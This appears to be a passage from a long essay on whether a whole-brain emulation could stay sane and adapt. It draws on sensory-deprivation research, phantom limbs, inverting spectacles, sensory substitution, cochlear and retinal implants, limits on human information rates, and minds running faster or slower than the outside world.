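Low input can even be pleasant. In the 1950s the physician John Lilly tried another way of cutting off stimulation, immersing people in body-temperature water with a face mask to breathe through. Today people pay to float in dark, quiet tanks of warm salt water, and studies have found that it calms them. A tank arguably removes more input than Hebb's cubicle did, because the water also relieves most of the pressure a bed puts on the skin. But a session usually lasts about an hour, and the person chose it and can climb out. Flotation shows that an absence of input is not distressing in itself, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a week without input, and weaker evidence about a lifetime.

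### People who have lost part of their input

Illness and injury can remove input for years rather than days. Amputation is the most common example. Doane cites a survey of 1,576 amputations, nearly 93 per cent of which led to some form of phantom limb, the feeling that the missing arm or leg is still there. People may feel it move, or feel a ring on a finger they no longer have. The brain seems to respond to missing signals by producing its own sensations, but amputees remain sane.

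This suggests a more specific worry than general madness, which is that a bodiless upload might feel a phantom of its entire body. In one study of 24 children, those who had lost a limb before the age of six had no phantoms, but an upload would normally be a copy of an adult brain with decades of experience of having arms and legs. Phantoms are also often painful, with some estimates as high as 75 per cent and others much lower. Hebb thought that the pain came directly from the drop in sensory activity, which left parts of the brain overexcitable and disrupted the timing of their signals. If he was right, keeping an upload's sensory neurons silent might cause chronic pain. Engineers could perhaps prevent it by adjusting the affected circuits, but they would first have to understand them.

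Other people lose far more than a limb.

| Situation | What is lost | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hebb's cubicle | Pattern in sight, sound and touch, for days | Hunger, breathing, posture, meals, some speech |
| High spinal injury | Most feeling and movement below the neck | Sight, hearing, smell, taste, balance, feeling in the face |
| Locked-in syndrome | Nearly all movement, including speech | Hearing, usually sight and often touch, and some control of the eyes |
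| Deafblindness | Most or all sight and hearing | Touch, smell, taste, movement, signals from inside the body |
| Upload with silent senses | All of it | Nothing |

A mind can survive the loss of most movement, of sight and hearing, or of nearly all feeling below the neck. Locked-in syndrome usually follows a brainstem stroke that cuts the pathways controlling the muscles but leaves the person awake and able to think. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir in this condition by blinking one eyelid. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, learned language through touch and wrote a dozen books. People paralysed from the neck down by a spinal injury go on working, studying and raising families.

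These cases do not show that a mind could survive losing all its input at once. Each person kept a large share of their input, though not the same share. Someone who copes without sight and hearing may be relying on touch. There is also a selection problem, because people have to communicate before anyone can learn how they are coping, and those whose minds failed along with their bodies may never have managed to. Keller adapted with an infant's brain, which an adult upload would not have.

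Bauby and Keller did have company. Words spelled into Keller's palm carried very little information compared with sight, but they were enough for her to take a full part in the world. If a small amount of language can keep a mind in order, an upload with only a text connection might do better than a student with bright light and a humming fan but almost nobody to talk to. Nobody has tested this, because even a person who communicates only in text has a body.

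### Whether a mind is partly a body

The claim so far has been that a mind deteriorates without input. Some philosophers argue instead that having a body is part of what makes a mind. Suppose a drug or a software change kept a bodiless upload calm, coherent and free of hallucinations indefinitely. That would fully answer the concern about deterioration but not the philosophers' objection, because on their view the upload would still not have a complete mind.

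This is the embodied mind theory, which treats a body as a necessary part of a mind. *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (Linssen and Lemmens, 2016) supports a version of it with evidence from the brain. Many brain areas are laid out as maps of the body or the visual field, including some in the frontal lobes, which people associate with abstract thought. Visual areas are active when someone imagines or anticipates a scene as well as when they look at one. The cerebellum, which controls skilled movement, also contributes to language and emotion. Abstract ideas seem to draw on bodily experience too, as when people say that prices go up because they watched water rise in a cup as children. Since the parts of the brain that run the body can't be cleanly separated from the parts that think, Linssen and Lemmens conclude that even an upload would need a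 body, though not necessarily a human-shaped one.

The evidence is good, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. It shows that human thought depends on brain structures that evolved to control a body, and a whole brain emulation would include those structures. An amputee's brain can still represent the missing hand. The argument from language is mostly about how people acquire ideas, and an upload would remember cups of water from childhood. None of this would help an emulation grown from scratch without a body, which might never acquire ordinary concepts.

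Rougier's example of fingertips poses a harder problem for uploading. Fingertips are soft and sensitive, so people can pick up a small object without the brain working out an exact grip. Wearing a thimble on each finger makes this noticeably harder. Part of the skill is therefore outside the brain, and no brain scan would capture it. But this is a reason to give an uploaded mind good fingertips, and it is a stronger objection to a crude body than to uploading itself.

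The philosopher Massimiliano Cappuccio (2017) argues in *Mind-upload* that the conflict is about identity and has nothing to do with functionalism, the view that a mind is what its parts do, whatever they are made of. On the embodied theory, which particular mind someone is depends on the details of the physical things that make it up. Uploading assumes that a mind can move from one physical vessel to another as a pattern of information, but Cappuccio objects that a pattern alone is not enough to pick out one individual mind. If he is right, no simulated body, however good, would solve the problem, because the upload might be healthy and still not be the person who was scanned. The objection gives no reason to think that the upload could not cope.

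### How good a simulated body would have to be

Rougier himself raises the obvious reply, which is to give the upload a body, either a robot in the real world or a simulated body in a simulated world. Linssen and Lemmens point out that a brain never receives light or sound, only electrical spikes from its nerves. With either kind of body, engineers would have to deliver the right spikes at the right times and respond properly to the spikes that came back, but they would not have to copy a body atom by atom.

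How much work this takes depends on where the emulation stops and the artificial body begins. Each eye has about 5 million cones and 100 million rods, but only about a million nerve fibres leading to the brain, because several layers of cells in the retina process the signals first. If the emulation stopped at the optic nerve, engineers would have to supply only about a million signals per eye, but they would also have to reproduce the retina's processing. If it included the retina, the emulated cells would do that processing and engineers could supply a simulated image, but they would have to scan and model many more cells. Linssen and Lemmens add that the emulation could extend to the nerves that meet the muscles and sense organs. The code there is fairly simple, and researchers understand it better than the codes inside the brain.

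The brain receives chemical signals as well as nerve signals. Zanichelli and colleagues say an emulation's body would have to supply hormones and other signalling molecules, along with light and sound. A simulated body that sent perfect nerve signals but no hormones might leave the emulation without normal hunger, sleepiness or fear. The exchange between body and brain would also have to stay accurate as the brain changed with experience, so a body that worked well in the first week might not work well in the tenth year.

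Present models are a long way from this. A simulated zebrafish larva can turn and swim to keep up with moving surroundings, like a real one. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that connecting brain models to a body and a world they can act on is not yet standard practice. They consider it an important test, because a model that behaves differently from the original animal is missing something. The same test would be hard to interpret with a human upload. If the upload were confused and miserable, researchers would have to work out whether the fault lay in its body or the scan of its brain.

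Some evidence suggests that a fairly crude body might be enough. Linssen and Lemmens describe people who control a robot that is little more than a camera and a microphone on wheels. They quickly feel that they are where the robot is, and if someone holds the robot over a cliff, their skin and brain respond as though they were in danger themselves. Low detail disrupts this feeling less than bad timing does. The feeling disappears if the picture lags behind their movements, if the posture they see does not match the one they feel, or if they touch an object somewhere other than where they see it.

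But those people still had their own bodies. They could feel the chair and their own breathing throughout, and if the illusion failed, they were back in the room. An upload whose simulation lagged would have no other surroundings to return to. The experiments therefore show how easily a person's sense of location can shift, but not what a person needs to stay well.

A small group in Doane's study bears more directly on the second question. Four students wore the translucent mask but could talk, listen to the radio and walk around. Two of them still hallucinated, one for the first time during a walk outdoors. Normal hearing, touch, movement and company did not make up for the loss of patterned vision. This is weak evidence because the group was so small, but it suggests that each sense may need varied input of its own, and that an upload whose simulated body had excellent vision but no sense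 of touch might have phantom sensations instead. People who have lost a sense live with such effects, and an upload probably could too, so a partial body seems more like a disability than a cause of insanity.

A mind would thus probably need much less input to stay sane than to feel at home. Varied, well-timed signals in each major sense, and somebody to talk to, might be enough to keep it sane. Feeling at home would take the soft fingertips, the hormones and the many small sensations that Rahnev lists. A mind that received plentiful but unfamiliar signals would face the separate problem of adjusting to new kinds of senses.

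Even an upload with a good body could lose its input, because it depends on equipment that it may not control. If the link to its body broke, it would be in the position Rougier describes. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, a fault that lasted one minute outside would last nearly 17 hours for the upload. A simple safeguard, unavailable to biological patients, would be to stop the emulation whenever its input failed and restart it after the repair, so that the upload noticed only a gap in time. This would protect an upload from accidents, but not from an operator who cut off its senses on purpose and left it running. Rougier notes that interrogators eventually turned Hebb's procedure into a method of torture.

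## A mind with new kinds of input

An upload's body, even if varied and responsive, might still send its brain unfamiliar kinds of signals. Its eyes might send signals in a new code, its skin might be a coarse grid of sensors, or its designers might have added an arm. The best guide to how it would cope is the experience of adults whose senses or limbs have changed. Some have spent months wearing spectacles that turn their view upside down, and others have learned to hear through electrodes, gained sight in middle age or practised with an extra thumb.

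### Critical periods

Plasticity works mostly by strengthening and weakening existing synapses. Some circuits change far more readily during a critical period in early life. In the classic demonstration, described in *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023), David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eyelid of newborn kittens shut for several months. After the eye was reopened, the kittens saw very poorly with it, and most cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process sight, responded only to the other eye. The same treatment had much less effect on an adult cat.

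Critical periods seem to end as the mechanisms that limit change in the brain mature. These include circuits that inhibit activity and the pruning of spare synapses. The damage isn't always permanent, since kittens can recover much of the lost vision if they later use both eyes together. But an upload copied from an adult would already have these limits in place.

### Upside-down spectacles

In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned everything he saw upside down and swapped left and right. At first tables, chairs and his own feet seemed to hang in the air. By the seventh day he felt more at home in the scene than ever before, especially when pacing rapidly up and down the room (Stratton, 1897, *Vision without inversion of the retinal image*).

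Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler ran much longer experiments at the University of Innsbruck from the 1930s onwards. Kohler wore reversing spectacles day and night for 124 days. Sachse, Beermann and colleagues (2017), in *The world is upside down*, describe the usual course. For the first three days, people held a cup upside down to be filled, or stepped over a ceiling lamp that appeared to be on the floor. By the fifth day, an object might suddenly look upright when they traced its outline with their hands. From the sixth day, on this account, they always saw the world upright and moved about without mistakes. Some rode bicycles and went on ski tours. When they took the spectacles off, everything looked upside down for a few minutes.

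A later experiment in Frankfurt confirmed only part of this. Four men wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. They could walk without a stick by the third day, and later they cycled and found their way through a crowded department store. Fine work stayed slow, and at the end of the experiment they still took about twice as long as normal to copy a model in building bricks. None of the men said the world had come to look upright.

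The Frankfurt researchers also tested the men's vision without relying on their descriptions. People unconsciously assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is bright at the top looks like a bump and one that is bright at the bottom looks like a dent. Turning the image over swaps the two. If the men's vision had righted itself, they should have gone back to their original answers, but three never did. The fourth began to give mixed answers on the fifth day. Brain scans showed no change in how the early visual areas mapped the field of view.

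Kohler's 124 days were far longer than any trial in Frankfurt, but the Innsbruck researchers reported upright vision from day six, so ten days in Frankfurt should have been enough to show it. The Innsbruck wearers may have meant that they no longer noticed the inversion, or that they knew at once which way up things were. Both groups agree that people can act skilfully in an inverted world after about a week. An upload with oddly arranged eyes might similarly learn to live with them even if the world still looked wrong.

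### Sight through the skin

Inverting spectacles change what a person sees but still use the visual nerves. Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues went further and substituted touch for sight in *Vision Substitution by Tactile Image Projection* (1969). They built a 20-by-20 grid of small vibrating points into the back of a dentist's chair and connected it to a television camera. A blind person sitting in the chair felt the camera's picture as a pattern on the skin. With training, people learned to tell lines apart, then shapes, then everyday objects such as a cup or a telephone.

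The person in the chair could aim the camera. People who controlled it came to perceive objects as being in front of them, but without control they tended to feel only a pattern of vibration on their backs. The picture was very coarse, with 400 points compared with the million or so nerve fibres that leave each eye.

Brain scans suggest that one sense can substitute for another because a brain area may be able to do its usual job with signals from a different sense. In sighted people, an area of visual cortex responds to the sight of bodies. Makin and Krakauer describe people blind from birth in whom, after long training, the same area responds to body shapes delivered by a substitution device.

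### Hearing and sight through electrodes

Cochlear implants are the most widely used artificial sense organs. A microphone picks up sound, and electrodes along the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, stimulate the auditory nerve. The signal is much cruder than in natural hearing, and how well people learn to use it depends heavily on when they became deaf.

*Delayed Auditory Brainstem Responses in Prelingually Deaf and Late-Implanted Cochlear Implant Users* (2015) compared how well 20 adults understood single words through their implants. The median score was 85 per cent for those who lost their hearing after learning to speak, and 22 per cent for those who were deaf before they learned. The groups differed by 6.5 years in average experience with the implant, so early deafness may not explain the whole gap. Scores in the early-deafened group ranged from 0 to 82 per cent, and the best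 of them understood about as much as a typical member of the other group.

Some of that variation probably reflects what the ear had heard before. Many of the 146 adults in *Long-Term Asymmetric Hearing Affects Cochlear Implantation Outcomes Differently in Adults* (2015) had worse hearing in one ear than the other.

| When hearing loss began | Average speech score, implant in the better ear | Average speech score, implant in the poorer ear |
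|---|---|---|
| After learning to speak | 48% | 48% |
| Before learning to speak | 47% | 19% |

People who had heard normally as small children did equally well whichever ear surgeons implanted. Those with early hearing loss did just as well if the implant was in their better ear, but much worse if it was in the poorer one. It looks as though some early or continuing experience of sound is enough to keep a pathway usable, since a critical period that simply closed would have held back both ears.

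Doctors usually advise against a cochlear implant after the age of five for children born profoundly deaf, according to *Candidacy for Cochlear Implantation in Prelingual Profoundly Deaf Adult Patients* (2022), and some adults who get little from the device stop using it. Yet early-deafened adults are often satisfied with their implants. *Functional Outcomes and Quality of Life after Cochlear Implantation* (2022) reports that even people who barely improved on hearing tests have been pleased with theirs. New input that a brain can't fully decode is evidently not always a burden, though people may find a device easier to like if they can take it off.

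Artificial sight has recently advanced by a similar route. In *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025), Frank Holz and colleagues tested a chip that sits under the retina and replaces light-sensitive cells lost to macular degeneration, a common eye disease of old age. Camera glasses project the scene onto the chip in infrared light. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could read noticeably smaller letters than before. These patients had seen normally for most of their lives, and the chip sends its signals to surviving retinal cells, so their brains had relatively little to relearn.

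### Gaining sight late

People who have never seen have no such experience to draw on. *Recovery from Early Blindness* (1963), by Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace, describes one of them, S.B., who had been blind since he was about ten months old and received new corneas at 52. He could soon read capital letters, which he had learned by touch at a school for the blind, and tell the time from a wall clock, because he had long felt the hands of his watch. He could not read lower-case letters, which nobody had taught him by touch. He also misjudged heights badly and could not read facial expressions.

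S.B. had crossed roads confidently when he was blind, but traffic terrified him once he could see it. He became depressed and died less than two years after the operations. His is one of the few cases that seem to fit the adaptation objection, since the new input made him less competent and less happy. But it is a single case, his eyesight remained imperfect, and part of his unhappiness seems to have come from comparing himself with people who had always seen.

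A much larger group has since gained sight in India. Project Prakash, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds children born with treatable blindness and arranges surgery. By 2013 it had screened more than 40,000 children and operated on over 400, according to *Restoring Vision through “Project Prakash”* (2013).

Makin and Krakauer report that children as old as 12 see some things immediately and even fall for the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines like those of a railway track make two equal bars look unequal. The illusion depends on treating a flat drawing as a scene with depth, so part of this ability must have developed without normal sight. A little light may have got through some children's cataracts, so it is hard to say how much developed with no visual experience at all.

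Other abilities take practice. Richard Held and colleagues, in *The Newly Sighted Fail to Match Seen with Felt* (2011), gave five of the project's patients an object to feel and then asked them to pick it out by sight. Soon after surgery they did little better than chance, but those the researchers could retest later had improved. Sharpness of vision is harder to improve. *Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery* (2023) found that several treated children could not get into regular schools because the schools would not make allowances for their poor acuity and unfamiliarity with print. Even so, the children gained usable sight, and the project has improved their quality of life.

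### A third thumb

An upload might also have limbs that no human has had. In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation*, Kieliba, Clode and colleagues (2021) gave 20 people a robotic thumb that fits on the little-finger side of the right hand. The wearer presses with the right big toe to pull the thumb across the palm, and with the left to pull it up towards the fingers. The volunteers trained in the laboratory and used the thumb at home for five days, for an average of about three hours a day. Another 11 people wore a version that did not move.

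The users improved on every training task, such as picking up several objects at once or stirring a cup they were holding in the same hand. They got better at touching the extra thumb to their fingertips, even when blindfolded. Doing sums aloud did not measurably slow them down as they built a tower of blocks. They also came to feel more strongly that the thumb belonged to their body. But the control group, using five ordinary fingers, still did better on most tasks, which suggests that an extra limb takes far more than five days to become useful.

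Brain scans before and after training showed a possible drawback. When the users moved their natural fingers without wearing the thumb, the activity patterns for the right hand's fingers were slightly less distinct from one another than before training, while those for the left hand were not. The difference between the users and the control group was not statistically significant when compared directly, and scans of 12 users seven to ten days later suggested that the effect was fading. Kieliba and colleagues could not tell whether the change was harmful, helpful or an unimportant side effect. They contrast their volunteers with people born with a working sixth finger, who can control all six normally.

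### The dispute over rewiring

Many popular accounts explain such feats by saying that the brain rewires itself. If a blind person's visual cortex can become a hearing or language area, an upload might be able to reassign its cortex to almost any new sense. Makin and Krakauer accept that connections change in strength, but argue that no region takes on a kind of processing it was not already equipped for, even in infancy.

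The best evidence against Makin and Krakauer may be an experiment on newborn ferrets, in which researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the pathway that leads to the auditory cortex. As adults, the ferrets could detect light through the rerouted connection, and they lost the ability when the researchers destroyed the part of the auditory cortex it led to. Makin and Krakauer reply that detecting a signal is a general operation that auditory cortex already performs on sound, and that the ferrets did not have to do anything specific to vision, such as telling which way a line slopes. This is a fair reading, but even on this reading a sensory area can use signals from a different organ if they are connected early enough, which is important for uploads.

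Makin and Krakauer also think some evidence for rewiring comes from the way scientists draw brain maps. A common method assigns each spot in the hand area to whichever finger activates it most. After a finger is amputated or numbed, researchers leave it out of the comparison, so its territory automatically goes to a neighbour. In one study that numbed a finger, the same "takeover" appeared in scans from before the injection when the analysts left that finger out, which shows that the neighbours' signals were already there.

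Blind people's sharper sense of touch may come mainly from practice rather than from the extra cortex. In one experiment, sighted people closed the gap after at most four days of practice.

Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, ran a more direct test by scanning three adults before a planned arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards. The participants moved their fingers during the early scans and tried to move their phantom fingers during the later ones. A program trained on the early scans to recognise each finger could still identify the phantom fingers well above chance. It was right about 90 per cent of the time for two participants and 67 per cent for the third, who had poor control of the hand even before surgery. Older studies had reported that the brain area for the lips spreads into the unused hand area,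 but Schone and colleagues found no sign of this.

Three people is a very small sample, but studying them before and after amputation avoids the main weakness of earlier work, which could only compare amputees with other people. The results also resemble those from 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier. *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) also reported maps of individual fingers decades after amputation. Tamar Makin is an author of all these papers and of the thumb study, so much of the evidence for stability comes from one researcher and her collaborators.

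Researchers have, however, seen remapping in people who lost a limb as children. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* (2018) reports on paralysed patients in whom surgeons rerouted a tendon so that a muscle that had bent the elbow now closed the hand. Over the following months, the brain activity that controlled the muscle moved from the elbow area towards the hand area. The study included only a few patients and presents its result as an indication rather than proof. The result may also fit the conservative view, because an area that already organised grasping could have begun to control a muscle now used for grasping.

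Stable maps would help an upload with a human-shaped body. If the brain came from an amputee, engineers could probably connect a simulated hand to the surviving map. Schone and colleagues note that electrically stimulating the cortex or the remaining nerves makes amputees feel sensations in the phantom limb, and they expect the stable map to help designers of long-term brain implants. For a body with wings or eight arms, the same stability would be a drawback, because the upload would have to control its new limbs with circuits made for the old ones, as the thumb's users controlled it with their toes.

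### What makes adjustment easier

In the successful cases, the new signals usually reach circuits that can already make sense of them. A cochlear implant works best in a brain that has learned to hear speech, and S.B. could read by sight only the letters he had already learned by touch.

It also helps if the input responds to what the person does. People in Bach-y-Rita's chair needed to steer the camera, and Innsbruck wearers saw objects turn upright as they traced them by hand. The volunteers with a moving thumb felt more in control of it, and felt more strongly that it had changed their body, than those who wore the fixed version for just as long.

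Gradual change probably helps too, though the evidence is thinner and comes mainly from birds. In *Incremental Training Increases the Plasticity of the Auditory Space Map in Adult Barn Owls* (2002), Brie Linkenhoker and Eric Knudsen fitted adult barn owls with prisms that shifted their view sideways. Owls normally adjust their hearing to match, but the adults adjusted very little to a large shift that came all at once. They adjusted much more when the researchers reached the same shift in small steps. Gradual change is not always necessary, since the Innsbruck and Frankfurt volunteers faced a complete inversion from the first morning and still coped.

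Engineers could use this evidence by giving a new upload a body close to its old one, letting it act from the first moment, and altering its senses gradually over months. S.B. could not adjust this gradually, because his sight arrived within weeks. None of the evidence covers a sense with no human counterpart, such as a direct feed of data from thousands of sensors. People would presumably have to receive it as something like a picture, a sound or a touch.

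### Making an emulated brain more plastic

One could argue that an emulated brain need not keep an adult's limits. If critical periods end because the brain restricts its own ability to rewire, engineers could lift those restrictions in software and let the upload learn like an infant. They would first have to know the rules by which synapses change, which are among the hardest things to get from a scan.

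Experiments on animals give the idea some support. In *Reactivation of Ocular Dominance Plasticity in the Adult Visual Cortex* (2002), Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues used an enzyme to break down part of the mesh of molecules that surrounds many mature neurons. When they covered one eye of an adult rat after this treatment, its visual cortex shifted towards responding to the other eye, as a young animal's would.

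The same mesh seems to protect memories. In *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure* (2009), Nadine Gogolla and colleagues dissolved it in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. Adult mice that then learned to fear a sound could lose the fear for good after hearing the sound repeatedly without harm. In untreated adults, this retraining only suppresses the fear, which can return. Losing a fear might be welcome, but an upload would not want its native language or its memory of its children to be as easy to overwrite. Stratton had no such treatment, but after a week in his lenses he noticed that his old mental picture of his body was paler and more blurred for the parts he had been seeing than for the parts he had not.

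A more plastic brain is also more vulnerable to bad input. When researchers surgically rotated the eyes of cats, neither kittens nor adults learned to correct for the rotation, and within days both had almost stopped using their sight. The adults' visual neurons recovered after normal vision returned, but the kittens' did not. An upload with an infant's plasticity and badly designed eyes might suffer lasting damage, while an ordinary adult brain would only be confused temporarily.

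Engineers could limit the danger by raising plasticity only in the circuits that receive the new signals, and only during training. They could also save a copy of the brain beforehand. Going back to the copy would recover the lost memories, but the upload would lose everything it had learned since. Merging the two versions would be difficult because a skill and a memory may depend on many of the same synapses.

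If Makin and Krakauer are right, even infant plasticity would not be enough for a truly new sense. They point out that most babies who have a stroke around birth grow up with lasting disabilities, although human brains are at their most plastic at that age. Strengthening or weakening synapses can't replace a missing circuit. Engineers would also have to add circuits, which is closer to redesigning the brain than to helping it adjust. It would usually be safer to leave the brain as it is and translate the new signals into ones it can already process, as a cochlear implant does with sound.

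## A mind with too much input, or too fast

Translating new signals into familiar ones makes them intelligible, but it doesn't increase how much a mind can handle. Brains already discard almost everything the senses deliver, so an upload with a thousand cameras and a permanent connection to every database in the world would probably discard most of the extra data rather than be overwhelmed by it.

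### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits of information a second, while human behaviour uses about ten. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The paper's simplest example is a typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist processes about ten bits a second. Random letters carry more bits each, but typists slow down sharply when copying them.

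People take in information slowly even before their fingers move. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the player took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits a second. Other tasks give similar rates.

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
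| Memorising a list of binary digits (world record) | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards (2018 record) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects at a glance | 30–50 |

According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Hick found in 1952 that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of choices. Each doubling of the choices adds one bit of information and the same delay, so people take in information at a constant rate however hard the task is.

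The figure for the senses comes mostly from the eye. One cone cell can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million cones in an eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather information about 100 million times faster than behaviour uses it, and they compare this to the difference between the flow of water through the Hoover Dam and the rate at which a person drinks.

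### What the comparison leaves out

The billion is everything the cones could transmit, whereas the ten covers only choices that affect a task. If a typist hits a key harder than usual, Zheng and Meister treat the extra force as noise. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the figure of ten for conscious tasks but objected that they also ignore the unconscious signals that keep people standing and walking. He said that including those signals would make the rate far higher.

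The sensory figure is uncertain too. Zheng and Meister calculate that an optic nerve can carry at most 100 million bits a second, but *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, estimates that only a million bits a second leave the retina and 100 or fewer reach conscious awareness. Even on those numbers, 10,000 times as much information leaves the eye as reaches awareness.

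Zheng and Meister doubt that we absorb much of the rest without noticing. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. Even if the cortex had learned perfectly that edges now lay within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, it would have gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, over the kittens' whole upbringing.

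Bits also measure how unpredictable a message is, not what it means. *Information Theory and Cognition* notes that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was uneasy about careless uses of it. A telegram announcing a death contains very few bits. A low rate of intake may therefore protect a mind from too much information, but it won't protect it from bad news.

Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is equally narrow. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, concluded from many kinds of data that it holds three to five chunks, fewer than the psychologist George Miller's rough estimate of seven in 1956. A chunk is a group of items that someone has learned to treat as one, so the twelve letters FBICIANSABBC are four chunks to a reader who knows the organisations. An upload could learn to pack more into each chunk, as experts do, but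 it would presumably still hold only about four chunks at a time.

### What more data would do

An upload that could hear a hundred conversations at once would probably follow only one, as people do at a party. Their ears pick up every voice, but the brain selects one speaker before it divides the sounds into words.

This protection is incomplete. The filtering starts in the retina, which compresses the image at least tenfold, and continues at later stages. Feeding data directly into a late stage would bypass the earlier filters, and nobody knows how a brain would respond. Extra input can also crowd out what matters. A party guest surrounded by a hundred voices stays sane but struggles to hear a friend. A hundred alarms would be worse, because alarms are designed to be hard to ignore. The likely harm is distraction, which the upload or its designers could reduce by switching off most of the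 channels.

An upload would need a wider bottleneck to use more data, and researchers don't know what causes the present one. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely, because Zheng and Meister cite a realistic model of simple decision-making that needed only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. They discuss the idea that brains follow one train of thought because they evolved to steer a body that can be in only one place. An upload could have several bodies, but its brain would still have the inherited design. Rebuilding it to think in parallel would be far more drastic than adding a sense, because it would change the part of the mind that combines goals, memories and perceptions into decisions. It might be easier to run several copies of the upload and give each a different stream to follow, which would let the group take in more without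 increasing what any single copy takes in.

### What brain implants could change

Biological people have the same bottleneck. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to connect brains to computers at high bandwidth because communicating through fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and say he could use a telephone instead.

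Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why extra electrodes would help less and less. A thousand times as many electrodes could record far more signals, but much of the recording would be unrelated to what the person wanted to say. Even a perfect decoder would have to wait for the person's next thought. The person would also have to confirm that they meant a decoded word and hadn't only considered it.

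Present implants are still well below this limit. One that decodes intended handwriting produces 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and one that decodes intended speech reaches 62 words a minute, about half the typist's rate. For someone who can't move or speak, either is a great gain. Zheng and Meister were less hopeful about implants for blindness and called attempts to stimulate the retina altogether unsuccessful. Results from Holz and colleagues' retinal chip now make that judgment look too pessimistic.

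Jiang doubts that an implant could install a skill such as playing the piano, which depends on a particular pair of hands as well as a brain, but leaves open whether it could add facts. He also points out that all measurements of human information rates come from people acting through ordinary bodies. Thought itself might be faster, but nobody has measured that.

### Fast minds in a slow world

An upload could run its whole brain faster, which no implant would allow. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". He expects the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, and typical ems to run about a thousand times as fast as people.

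Speeding up a mind doesn't by itself overload it. If an upload's simulated body and surroundings speed up by the same factor as its mind, every signal arrives at the same point in its experience as before, so it can't notice the change. Problems arise when the mind and its surroundings run at different speeds. If the mind runs *k* times faster than the outside world, one outside second lasts *k* seconds for the upload, and a stream of *R* bits per outside second becomes *R*/*k* bits per experienced second.

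| Speed-up factor | One outside second lasts | A billion bits per outside second become | Someone outside, speaking normally, says one word every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/120 | 0.008 seconds | 120 billion per experienced second | 0.003 seconds |
| 1 | 1 second | 1 billion | 0.4 seconds |
| 1,000 | Almost 17 minutes | 1 million | 6 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 1,000 | 4 days |

An upload running 1,000 times faster than a person would still receive a million bits per experienced second, far more than the ten a person uses, but nearly all of them would repeat what it had already seen. Each frame of a film shown at 30 frames a second would seem to last 33 seconds. Voices would be inaudible, because a tone of 1,000 vibrations a second would seem to slow to one. The upload's eyes would collect a thousandth as much light per experienced second, so unless engineers amplified the signal, a well-lit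 room would look about as dark as a garden under a full moon.

A fast mind facing the ordinary world would therefore be short of input, and might suffer some of the effects of sensory deprivation. It would lack live events and company, but it could still read, because stored text isn't limited to the speed of outside events. A novel that took it ten hours to read would take 36 seconds of outside time.

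The remedy is to give the upload surroundings that run equally fast, such as a simulated town with neighbours at the same speed. The neighbours' computers would also have to be fairly close. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 30 kilometres, which the upload would experience as a tenth of a second. A signal through optical fibre to the far side of the Earth and back takes about a fifth of a second, so the upload would wait more than three minutes for a reply.

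Slow uploads would have the opposite problem. The Fudan University simulation of a human-sized brain ran at 1/120 of normal speed. To a mind running at that speed, a two-hour film would seem to last one minute, and a person outside would speak about 19,000 words in each minute the mind experienced. If the first human uploads run slowly, they will be most likely to find the live world too fast. Their operators could record events and replay them at a bearable pace, but the uploads would fall further behind every day. Biological people would be in much the same position among machines that ran 120 times as fast.

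### People in a world that speeds up

In *Future Shock* (1970), the writer Alvin Toffler argued that people become stressed and disoriented when too much changes in too short a time. Unlike a traveller with culture shock, a person whose own society has changed cannot go home. Toffler warned of a "massive adaptational breakdown" unless people learned to control the pace of change.

Some of his evidence came from the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who scored events such as marriage, a new job or the death of a spouse by how much readjustment each one required. In a 1970 study of more than 2,500 sailors, Rahe and colleagues found that men with higher scores were more likely to fall ill on their next voyage. But the correlation was only about 0.12, so the scores accounted for between 1 and 2 per cent of the variation in illness. The scores also measured upheavals in private life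 rather than exposure to new technology.

Research on information overload supports a milder claim. *The Concept of Information Overload* (2004), a review by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, describes a common pattern in which more information improves people's decisions up to a point, then makes them worse. That point varies greatly with the circumstances. In a well-known experiment from 2000, shoppers who saw 24 jams were much less likely to buy one than shoppers who saw six. But in 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on having too many options and found that the average effect was close to zero.

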